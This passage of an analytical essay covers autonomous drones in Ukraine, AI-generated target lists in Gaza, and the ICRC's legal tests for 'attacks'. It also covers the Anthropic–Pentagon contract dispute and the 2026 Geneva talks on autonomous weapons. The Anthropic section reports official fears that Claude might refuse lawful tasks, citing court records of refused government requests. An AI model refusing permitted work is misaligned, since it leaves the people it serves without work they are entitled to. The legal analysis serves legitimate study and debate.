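In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone often loses its link in the last moments of an attack. The usual remedy is target lock. The operator chooses and marks a target on the video feed, and software on the drone then tracks that part of the image and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones work this way. Ukrainian firms also sell the function as a module that fits different drones.

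Russia uses the same technology on a large scale. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a winged drone of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in their garages and that at first reportedly cost about $300. Russian forces reportedly launched around 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. In the standard version, once the operator has locked on to something that moves and stands out from its background, the software follows it without recognising whether it is a tank or a lorry.

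These drones are not autonomous weapons under the definition states use in Geneva, because a person picks the individual target. They resemble the naval commander's missile, but the time between decision and impact is much shorter. Little can change in a few seconds, although a soldier can surrender in that time and the drone would not detect it. A tracker that relies on contrast and movement could also switch from the marked vehicle to another that crosses in front of it, which is more a failure of aim than of target selection.

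A Ukrainian operation in June 2025 is harder to classify. Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries to the edge of Russian air bases and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. It said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and planned the routes, but this account does not make clear whether anyone had assigned each drone a particular aircraft. Parked warplanes are military objectives by nature, so assigning individual targets matters less here than it would in a town.

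### Cases in which the drone may have picked the target

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop drones that use machine learning. There is more evidence now, mostly about Russian weapons, and much of it comes from Ukrainian officials.

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that runs an image-recognition network on a small commercial computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used it as a fully autonomous weapon. The best evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication. Earlier ones, recovered in June and July, contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have reached them.

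CSIS also relays an account of a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us detected a cluster of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose their targets and made decisions as a group. But the incident predates the change in hardware. If those seven drones carried modems like the ones Ukraine recovered that summer, an operator might have redirected them.

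The most detailed case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by the New York Times. An operator is believed to have programmed a Molniya to fly to a petrol station, where software would pick the final target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise. The evidence is of several sorts:

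- the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator;
- about six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal;
- each contained a Jetson Orin, whose unencrypted memory held images of the terrain for navigation;
- the code, according to Ukrainian experts, specified which kinds of target to attack.

The first three points show that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight. They would also be true of a drone that flew to a fixed point without choosing a target. The case that this drone chose its target therefore depends on its code, and the description of that code comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that Ukrainian officials showed them, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

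Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. CSIS's study mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, so "first" depends on what counts as documented. "Fully autonomous" is also debatable, because it depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person selected it and the drone only chose where to aim, but if it was a tank of propane, the drone selected it from a class of objects. The chair of the Geneva talks made much the same distinction in September 2026, and this case is very close to the boundary.

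The drone failed to clear a block of flats on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths did not result from it choosing the wrong target. A pilot with a working camera might have avoided the building, but people made the decision that put civilians in most danger, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. The city has since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition, a cheap form of the deception that the ICRC expected enemies to use.

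Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, searched for targets in what their makers called "Terminator mode", and killed Russian soldiers. The government has not confirmed this, and a developer may gain from advertising what his drones can do. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, gave the claim some support when he told the New York Times, according to Tom's Hardware, that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said that Ukraine had recently tested an autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the drones autonomously targeted people, which the ICRC wants states to prohibit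 even when the weapons are predictable.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

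The officers said the army had manually checked a random sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent correct, and then allowed wide use of the list. After that, some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he had contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

The Israeli army denied this account, telling the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine every target to verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's rules. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Without the army's records,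 outsiders cannot establish how common the 20-second check was.

If the figures were right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Not everyone on the list became the target of a strike, and the error rate depended on whom the army counted as a militant. The only error the check could catch was a woman wrongly marked as a fighter, so it would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old telephone.

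The number of names officers reject would be better evidence of how well they review a list than the number of seconds they spend on each name. An experienced analyst might spot an obvious mistake in 20 seconds that a tired one might miss in 20 minutes. If a list of 1,000 names contains 100 mistakes and the officers reject ten names, at least 90 mistakes remain. The experiments on automation bias suggest that officers will reject few names when a machine is usually right. Their approval is a useful check only if they have other evidence and could realistically reach a different conclusion.

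Much less is public about the war with Iran. Small Wars Journal mentions AI-assisted targeting as already in use there. It explains that under current American concepts, AI may help detect, identify or rank targets, while a person keeps authority over the decision to attack. This describes how the process is supposed to work and includes no approval times, refusals or error rates for Iran, so there is no basis for judging whether officers there checked targets more or less carefully than those in Abraham's account.

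The ICRC distinguishes decision-support software such as Lavender from autonomous weapons because its user can know before the strike who will be hit, where and when. Unlike the crew that launches a Harpy, an officer given a name by Lavender can ask for more evidence, consider who else is in the building, or wait. If he approves the target after a glance, he has neglected his duty to verify it even though he had the means to do so. The ICRC has therefore addressed such software separately, urging that it support human judgement rather than replace it.

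This legal distinction is sound, but it means that a treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons would not apply to Lavender, even if nobody could explain its scores. A government could comply with the treaty and still kill people based on a list that nobody had properly checked. Prohibiting all such software would be a poor solution because the same tools can also warn an analyst that a target is next to a school. Rules about how armed forces verify targets would address the problem more directly.

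### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. As described, neither limit would cover software that proposes targets to a person.

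Negotiations failed in February 2026. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. This label is more commonly applied to foreign adversaries, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in military work.

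Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). This claim is about present technology, and the answer could change later. It is plausible because a large model accepts almost any input, so testers would have to cover a far wider range of situations than for a munition that recognises a single radar signal. But reliability depends on the task and the setting, and a general statement about frontier models can't show that every narrow use of one in an autonomous weapon would be unsafe.

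The department argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a use that the law permits, which did not require it to show that the models were reliable enough. Officials also feared that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. The court record described refusals of some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Both sides were therefore worried about predictability, since Anthropic feared that a model might strike the wrong target and the department feared that one might stop working.

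There is a good case that elected governments should set military policy. A company's terms of service are a weak substitute for law because the company can change them or lose the contract to a competitor with fewer scruples. But "all lawful uses" is only as protective as the law, and states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons. In practice, the department would apply its own reading of the law, along with Directive 3000.09.

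The dispute also separates knowledge of the model from responsibility for strikes, which the tracing condition requires in one person. The company's engineers know the model's weaknesses best, while the commanders who would answer for a strike work for the department. A commander who overrules the engineers needs another source of knowledge about the model, such as the department's own tests.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation under one of them unlawful. That statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

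The federal appeals court in Washington had already refused to suspend the other designation during the case, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The second statute is broader, covering anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system operates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant. The majority also rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

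The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the ruling "completely validates" its position. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed and was considering further review. After the September ruling, the department could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies could still use it. The judges interpreted procurement law and did not decide whether Claude could select targets safely or whether the law of war would allow it to.

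### What public evidence cannot show

Armed forces rarely disclose how involved a person was in a given strike, and outsiders have trouble determining it. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet munition, says the weapon has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggests that software guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator described a feature that "takes over and does the job" at the end. These accounts could all be accurate if they describe different strikes by the same model.

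Wreckage can show that a drone had no antenna or that its computer could recognise lorries, but it can show what instructions the crew gave before launch only if the drone's memory survives. As Small Wars Journal points out, a weapon without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. For target lists, the relevant evidence is in classified records of who approved which targets, on what information, and how often they refused.

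The people who do talk have reasons to slant their accounts. A manufacturer may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to a customer and deny it to a journalist. A government under attack has reason to describe the enemy's weapons as uncontrolled, and a government that has promised human control has reason to claim that a person controlled every strike. The known cases, like those in the air-defence inquiries, are mostly failures. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how many autonomous strikes there have been, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate to compare with that of human crews.

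Counting weapons would not help much either. The Molniya drone flew in large numbers in 2025 with software that followed an operator's choice of target. By mid-2026 Russia was reportedly testing versions that selected targets without an operator, and these would look much the same from the ground.

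## Whether control must cover each attack: the ICRC's 2025 answer and the alternatives

Even if investigators proved that a drone had picked its own target, a court would still have to decide which human decision to judge. Whoever launched the drone may have done so an hour before the strike, without knowing what it would hit. Most of the duties that protect civilians apply to each "attack", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition is easy to apply when a gunner fires at a target he has chosen. It is harder to apply when one activation leads to ten strikes over two hours, which could count as one attack or ten. The attack could begin when the commander activates the weapon or when the weapon finds a target.

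### Thirteen attacks, eight, five or two

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that vagueness about the word "attack" has held back the debate. Autonomous weapons are unlawful from the start if every shot is an attack and a commander must judge each one. But if everything that follows one activation is a single attack, one judgement can cover a great deal of autonomous activity.

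The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates the problem of counting attacks with a commander who uses an autonomous weapon twice in a day. At noon he activates it against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock he activates it against four tanks guarding the main routes of a city, and it fires six shots. He has launched thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik counts five, because he groups strikes close together in time and space. Presumably the platoon is one attack and the tanks on separate routes are four more. In Kwik's approach, the grouping also determines how often the commander must verify targets again or consider cancelling.

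The starting point of an attack is just as uncertain. SIPRI (2021) discussed several possibilities in a study of gaps in the law. If an attack begins when it directly endangers someone, it could begin when the weapon is activated, identifies a potential target, or selects one. If an attack begins with the act that sets the violence in motion, it most plausibly begins at activation. SIPRI left open how far ahead of a strike a commander may make the legal assessments, and how long they stay valid.

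### The ICRC's answer

In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC answered both questions. It counts a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, even if the weapon strikes that target several times at once, and it holds that each attack begins when the weapon is activated. If a weapon engages ten targets after one activation, it therefore carries out ten attacks, all of which began before anyone knew what the targets would be.

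The ICRC reasons that only people can make the assessments the law requires, and that they must make them by the time they activate the weapon because no person takes part in selecting or engaging targets after that. The commander cannot know which strikes will occur, so he must judge every strike that could occur, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. He must also allow for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" before the strike.

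Treating the attack as beginning at activation also protects civilians after launch, because the duty to break off an attack that turns out to be unlawful then applies for the whole flight. A commander who learns after an hour that refugees have entered the area would have to stop the weapon if he can.

The ICRC finds a precedent in the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. Soldiers mining a road must judge beforehand whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, although nobody knows which vehicle will set off the mine. States have therefore accepted that people can make a legal judgement before there is a particular target.

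The comparison is imperfect because a mine stays where soldiers put it, while a munition like the Harpy searches for targets, a difference that Sari considers crucial. Unlike a minelayer, the Harpy's crew knows only the area where the explosion will be, not the exact spot. But the crew knows more about what kind of object will trigger the strike, and any strike will come within hours. Mines can remain active for decades, by which time the original judgement is worthless. This is a reason to copy the protocol's starting point only with strict time limits.

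The activation rule otherwise allows very long attacks. If a ship's crew leaves a Phalanx gun in automatic mode for a week and it fires at a missile on the sixth day, then under the rule the attack began days before the enemy launched the missile. Such a long attack does little harm at sea, where little besides a real threat could trigger the gun. But Article 36 (2015) insisted that an attack must have limits in time and space.

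### Why the target's legal status must last

The ICRC concludes that a commander can judge all possible strikes only if there are few of them. A commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes over a few square kilometres of empty desert can think through nearly everything that might happen, but nobody can do this for a weapon that searches a province for a day. The ICRC's proposed limits on area and duration are therefore needed to make this judgement, as well as to reduce risk.

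Another reason for limiting targets is that the commander classifies the target before the weapon finds it, and the classification must still be correct when the weapon strikes. The ICRC would allow only targets whose legal status "will likely remain stable" until then. Objects that are military by nature, such as radars, usually meet this condition, but a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross does not, because its status depends on the enemy's intentions, which may change and which no sensor can detect. Under Additional Protocol I, a commander who is in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or school, must presume that it is civilian, and the commander cannot resolve such doubt about an object that nobody has found yet.

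A strike can be unlawful even when the target's status is stable. For example, civilians may have gathered around a radar since the weapon was activated. Limiting the types of target helps to prevent strikes on the wrong object but does much less to protect civilians near a legitimate target.

The ICRC is more flexible about how commands count military advantage. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess it for an attack "as a whole" and not for isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes. If a force sends loitering munitions against several radars in one operation against enemy air defences, the commander may value the destruction of each radar by what it contributes to that operation. But the operation must have definite limits, and the commander must still assess the proportionality of each expected strike. If the strikes are unconnected,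 the commander must assess the advantage of each separately.

### Judgement closer to the strike

Others want a person to make the judgement when the weapon finds its target. Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued at an ICRC meeting in 2016 that a machine must not identify and attack a military objective without a human legal judgement about attacking that specific objective at that time. Human Rights Watch took a similar position at an online consultation of the Group of Governmental Experts in May 2025, saying that control "should be exercised at the time of attack, not long before", because people have to assess proportionality in surroundings that change quickly (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). The simplest way to meet this demand is for a person to approve every strike, although one approval might cover several shots at the same target.

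Sari agrees that a commander cannot finish the job at activation, but he does not conclude that a person must approve each strike. He divides target verification into four steps:

- gathering information about a possible target;
- assessing how reliable this information is;
- deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target;
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was assessed.

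Before launching a Harpy, people complete only the legal step of verification, and they do so for a whole category of radars. The munition does much of the rest during its search. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues until the weapon has found its target, so it still binds the people who planned the attack while the munition searches.

He makes the same argument about proportionality, since nobody can estimate the harm around an unknown target. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who decides, though this slows the weapon down. It can weigh harm against advantage by itself, but present AI is not good enough to do this. Or its makers can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which is technically easier but makes the weapon much less useful.

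Sari is right that nobody can confirm the identity of an object before finding it. His claim about proportionality is less convincing, because soldiers who lay mines already have to assess expected harm without a particular target. He and the ICRC are also closer than they seem, since the ICRC lets machines perform technical tasks such as matching signals and asks people to judge whether those tasks will be enough in the circumstances. The practical difference is that the ICRC's rule forbids a commander to launch if he cannot foresee enough at activation, while Sari would let him launch if a person or the weapon could reliably make the missing checks later.

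### One judgement for the mission, or for the design

At the other extreme, a commander could treat everything after activation as one attack and make a single judgement about it. The nearest official support for this is the declarations by the ten states, but these concern only how to count military advantage, so they do not make a two-hour mission one attack under the other rules. Kwik rejects this reading as too broad and counting each shot as too narrow.

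A more radical view is that good design and testing are enough if they make lawful results sufficiently likely. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* comes close to this view, proposing that weapons be certified instead of controlled. William Boothby, a former British military lawyer, accepts part of the reasoning. Sari reports that, for Boothby, if no person could ensure compliance in advance, the autonomous system must make the necessary judgments. But Boothby doubts that any system could do this lawfully in the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

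Governments that favour early control rely on more than design. Varella reports that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany told the consultation that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target. Australia's control measures included testing and mission limits. France said compliance would depend on the quality of the framework people set for an operation, including its limits in time and space, and that some situations would need more direct control. Russia named similar measures but wanted each state to choose its own. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey also rejected any requirement of constant direct control.

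These positions are closer to the ICRC's than they appear from their labels. The ICRC said in the same consultation that it too does not ask for direct control at all times. It disagrees with most of these governments about how strict the limits must be and whether a treaty should impose them.

Wood (2025) says critics of autonomous weapons should identify actual problems "rather than chasing phantom concerns". If the only problem is how often the weapons break the law, a good enough test record could settle the matter. But Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky make a moral case against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on attacks better than people do, so no test result could answer it.

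### A strict rule with agreed exceptions

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reject the search for one level of human control that suits every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they say that human control must serve three purposes. A person must act as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, must be someone others can hold accountable, and must ensure that a moral agent decides whether to use force.

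Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule is strict because people are unsure how autonomous weapons will behave. The slides *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) quote it as allowing only the two lowest levels of autonomy unless states have agreed on an exception. At those levels a person chooses the target, with software at most suggesting options. One exception they propose is for weapons that only defend against objects in well-structured surroundings. For these weapons, which could include a Phalanx on a warship, a supervisor who can override the weapon's choice is enough.

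Their chapter *Autonomy in weapons systems and its meaningful human control* (2021) calls this approach differentiated and prudential. It is differentiated because the required control depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and prudential because the strict rule applies until states agree otherwise. States that want more autonomy would therefore have to persuade the others, a burden that falls on those who want limits in an ordinary negotiation. But a state that never accepted the default would not be bound by it, and states with large weapons programmes have little reason to accept it.

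Other proposals let control vary without such a default. At the May 2025 consultation, Ireland listed factors such as the surroundings, the kind of target and the weapon's predictability, and suggested that a weapon over the open sea might need less direct control than one in a town. Human Rights Watch objected that a weapon built for remote places is likely to spread or be misused. It argued that the level of human control should determine which settings are acceptable, not the reverse. This is a fair warning about relying on a commander's description of the setting. An agreed list of exceptions would help, since anyone could check whether a weapon designed for use at sea had appeared in a city.

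### A radar beside a hospital

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. A crew launches a munition to hunt one type of air-defence radar over 400 square kilometres (20 by 20). It will search for two hours, which is within the Harpy's reported limit of two and a half. Staff know of five such radars, all on lorries and none near civilians. A hospital stands 8 kilometres from the nearest one. Forty minutes after launch, the enemy parks that radar beside the hospital and switches it on. The munition recognises the signal correctly and dives.

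The radar is still a military objective by nature, but the expected harm to patients and staff has changed and might well be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying one radar. If the enemy meant the hospital to shield the radar, the enemy broke the law too, but the attacker still has duties towards the patients.

| View | What it requires here | Who answers for the strike |
|---|---|---|
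| A person judges each strike (Human Rights Watch, Moyes) | Someone sees the surroundings and refuses | Whoever approved it, if the hospital was visible to them |
| Each target is an attack that begins at activation (ICRC) | The commander foresees such a move and limits the mission, or does not launch | The commander, if the move was reasonably foreseeable |
| Verification continues until the weapon finds its target (Sari) | A person or the weapon checks the surroundings after launch, or the weapon breaks off | Those who planned or decided on the attack |
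| Strikes close in time and space form one attack (Kwik) | The commander judges this strike separately from distant ones | The commander |
| One activation is one attack | The commander weighs total expected harm against total advantage | The commander, for the overall judgement only |
| Design and testing suffice | The crew uses a certified weapon as instructed | The state, and perhaps no individual |
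| A person chooses unless states agree otherwise (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | A person chooses the radar, since no defensive exception fits | The person who chose |

Under the ICRC's rule, the commander has to consider where the radars could be by the end of the mission. At 30 kilometres an hour, a lorry could cover the 8 kilometres to the hospital in 16 minutes. If its crew needs ten minutes to pack up and set up again, the radar could transmit from there 26 minutes after launch. A 20-minute mission would rule out this danger, at least from the radars that staff know about. In two hours, any of the five could reach any point in the area that has a road, because the longest straight line across it takes less than an hour to drive.

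The commander could also program the munition not to strike within a kilometre of the hospital. This would remove about 3 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the area, provided the munition can locate a signal precisely enough. The mission would still be useful, and a commander who skipped this step could hardly claim to have taken all feasible precautions. But if the area also contained fifty villages, excluding a circle of the same size around each would remove about 40 per cent of it, and a smaller mission would make more sense. The treaty the ICRC wants would forbid the original mission, because it would restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

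If a person has to approve the strike, the mission can go ahead without anyone predicting the move. But the munition then needs a data link that works under jamming, and the operator needs a picture of the surroundings, not just a symbol for a hostile radar. The operator may also have little time, because the crew can switch the radar off again and, according to the Harpy's manufacturer, the munition aborts its attack if the signal stops.

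Counting each activation as one attack matters if the crew launches five munitions with one command, but not if it launches a single munition that destroys itself in its first strike. Suppose that four of the five strikes would harm nobody and that the fifth has a 2 per cent chance of occurring beside the hospital, where it would kill 30 people. The mission's expected number of deaths is 0.6, which may seem acceptable for five radars. But if the fifth munition does find the radar at the hospital, it will kill 30 people for one radar, and the commander might never approve that strike if he foresaw it. He could miss this possibility by looking only at the overall figure, but the ICRC's rule requires him to consider it.

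Certifying the design would not have helped, because nothing malfunctioned. Tests could show how reliably the munition recognises the radar, but not where the enemy will park it. Designers could add a map of hospitals, which would protect this one but not a field hospital that opened the day before.

### Does "all possible strikes" demand certainty?

The ICRC says that commanders must "ensure" that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. No weapon could meet this standard if it is taken literally. Suppose tests show that a munition mistakes one civilian transmitter in 10,000 for a hostile radar. A mistaken strike is then possible, so the commander cannot ensure that all possible strikes are lawful. Testing the munition less would not solve this problem, because the commander would then know too little about what could trigger it.

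The wording also resembles a proposal that states rejected in the 1970s. According to Sari, one of the ICRC's draft texts for Additional Protocol I said that attackers "shall ensure" the correct identification of their targets. Britain objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute obligation. The conference instead required attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify targets, so a commander who has done this does not break the rule merely because the target turns out to be civilian.

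The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" solves part of the problem. The commander need not consider every conceivable event, such as an enemy officer hiding a radar inside a hospital ward for the first time in the war. But he cannot benefit from carelessness, because he is judged by what a reasonable commander would have foreseen with the information available. If the enemy had parked radars beside hospitals twice that month, a commander who had not read the reports would still be at fault.

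But the phrase determines which events a commander must consider, not how likely those events must be before he has to call off the attack. The known error rate of one in 10,000 is foreseeable, and if every foreseeable risk ruled out an attack, the ICRC would have to prohibit the warship guns that it wants only to restrict. In its 2024 treaty language, the ICRC asks instead for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects, which is also the more sensible reading of the 2025 rule.

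Even for ordinary weapons, states disagree about how certain the law requires an attacker to be that a target is lawful. Sari compares several standards. An older ICRC commentary tells attackers to seek more information even if there is only slight doubt. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt to civilians only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. A standard that is adequate for one strike may be too weak for a mission with many strikes, because the risks add up.

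Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause. This approach can make the ICRC's rule workable. For each kind of strike that is reasonably foreseeable, the commander would ask how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether a feasible precaution would prevent it. In the radar case, he would have to exclude the hospital from the search area because of the 2 per cent chance of killing 30 people. If he could not, he would have to decide whether the raid was important enough to accept that risk, as he would with a bomb that might miss. This judgement is demanding, but people can make it. It also preserves the valuable part of the rule, that a good average result does not excuse an obviously unacceptable strike.

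### How design and control over each attack interact

A commander needs information from the weapon's designers and testers to judge its possible strikes. The Harpy's strikes are relatively easy to foresee because it confirms a target by the hostile signal itself. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by features learned from examples. These features are only proxies for what makes an object a lawful target, so a commander needs to know how reliable they are where he will use the bomb. Testers also depend on the commander to use the weapon only under the conditions they tested.

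Some forms of control over an attack also require suitable hardware. A commander cannot recall a munition that has no data link, or exclude a hospital from the search area of a munition that cannot locate signals accurately. The ICRC wants any weapon that people cannot stop after launch to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates the weapon.

A weapon's design can also leave important choices open. A pilot who releases a SPICE-250 bomb normally assigns it a particular target. According to the manufacturer, the user's policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and a later version might select the second target automatically. Reviewers who approved the bomb for assigned targets would have learned little about whether a commander could foresee which second target it would select.

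The two kinds of control conflict when a feature improves one but weakens the other. A data link lets a person refuse a strike, but the enemy can jam it, and it may reveal where the munition is. Greater speed helps a weapon hit a radar before its crew switches it off, but leaves a supervisor less time to notice the hospital. Software that recognises more kinds of target may make fewer mistakes with each, but the commander has to consider more possible strikes beforehand.

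Jamming forces designers to choose between these aims, because they must decide in advance what the munition does when it loses contact. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, nobody can stop a strike beside the hospital. The commander should then launch it only if he would be willing to launch it without a link.

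## What states agreed in September and November 2026

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The elements call for control and human judgment, but they omit the prohibition of unpredictable weapons that the ICRC wants and that earlier drafts had largely included. On 21 November, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the Group two years to develop the instrument itself, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

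### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the Group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States could therefore work on the content of the rules before deciding whether they would be legally binding. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the Group had spent 30 days in formal meetings on this task, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. From 2024 the Group worked on a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on.

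The November 2024 draft would have prohibited states from using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS had a softer draft that described such judgement and control as needed to comply with the law and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it. A state that used a weapon without this control would have broken a prohibition under the first draft, whatever the weapon hit, but would have neglected a recommended way of obeying other rules under the second.

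The term "context-appropriate" suited governments that disagreed about when a person has to act. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether it meant people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions). A government could accept the term whether it answered no, because it wanted a person to judge each strike, or yes, because it relied on planning and mission limits.

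According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair also moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made it look less like a description of duties that every state already has and more like an addition that states could accept or refuse.

The United States consistently opposed both "meaningful human control" and the new phrase as fixed formulas, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. At the March 2026 session it rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Good faith describes a person's state of mind, so a commander who honestly misjudged a weapon he did not understand might meet that standard. Many delegations said this wording would not protect civilians well enough. When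 opponents of "control" argued that the word does not appear in humanitarian law, Pakistan answered that the Group should ask whether its safeguards suit the present century rather than whether the words are old.

In September, delegates describing the adopted text spoke of "control and human judgment", and Italy added that people exercise them directly or indirectly. This wording kept "control" for the states that wanted a strong rule, "judgment" for the United States, which had used that term since 2012, and "indirectly" for governments that rely on control before activation. But it no longer has an adjective that sets a minimum. Even "context-appropriate" would have required a state to explain why its arrangements suited the context.

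The word order is also a minor problem, because "human" modifies only "judgment" in the phrase as delegates quoted it, so a government could claim that software supplies the control. That reading would be strained, since the same report affirms that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but it was easy to rule out. On the last day of the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to do so by attaching "human" to both nouns.

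### How the July draft dealt with unpredictable weapons

According to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, the chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July. In its treatment of unpredictable weapons, this draft came closer to the ICRC's position than the text that states adopted eight weeks later. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes four relevant paragraphs:

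- paragraph 32 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires;
- paragraph 36 required human judgement and control, with four specific measures for achieving them;
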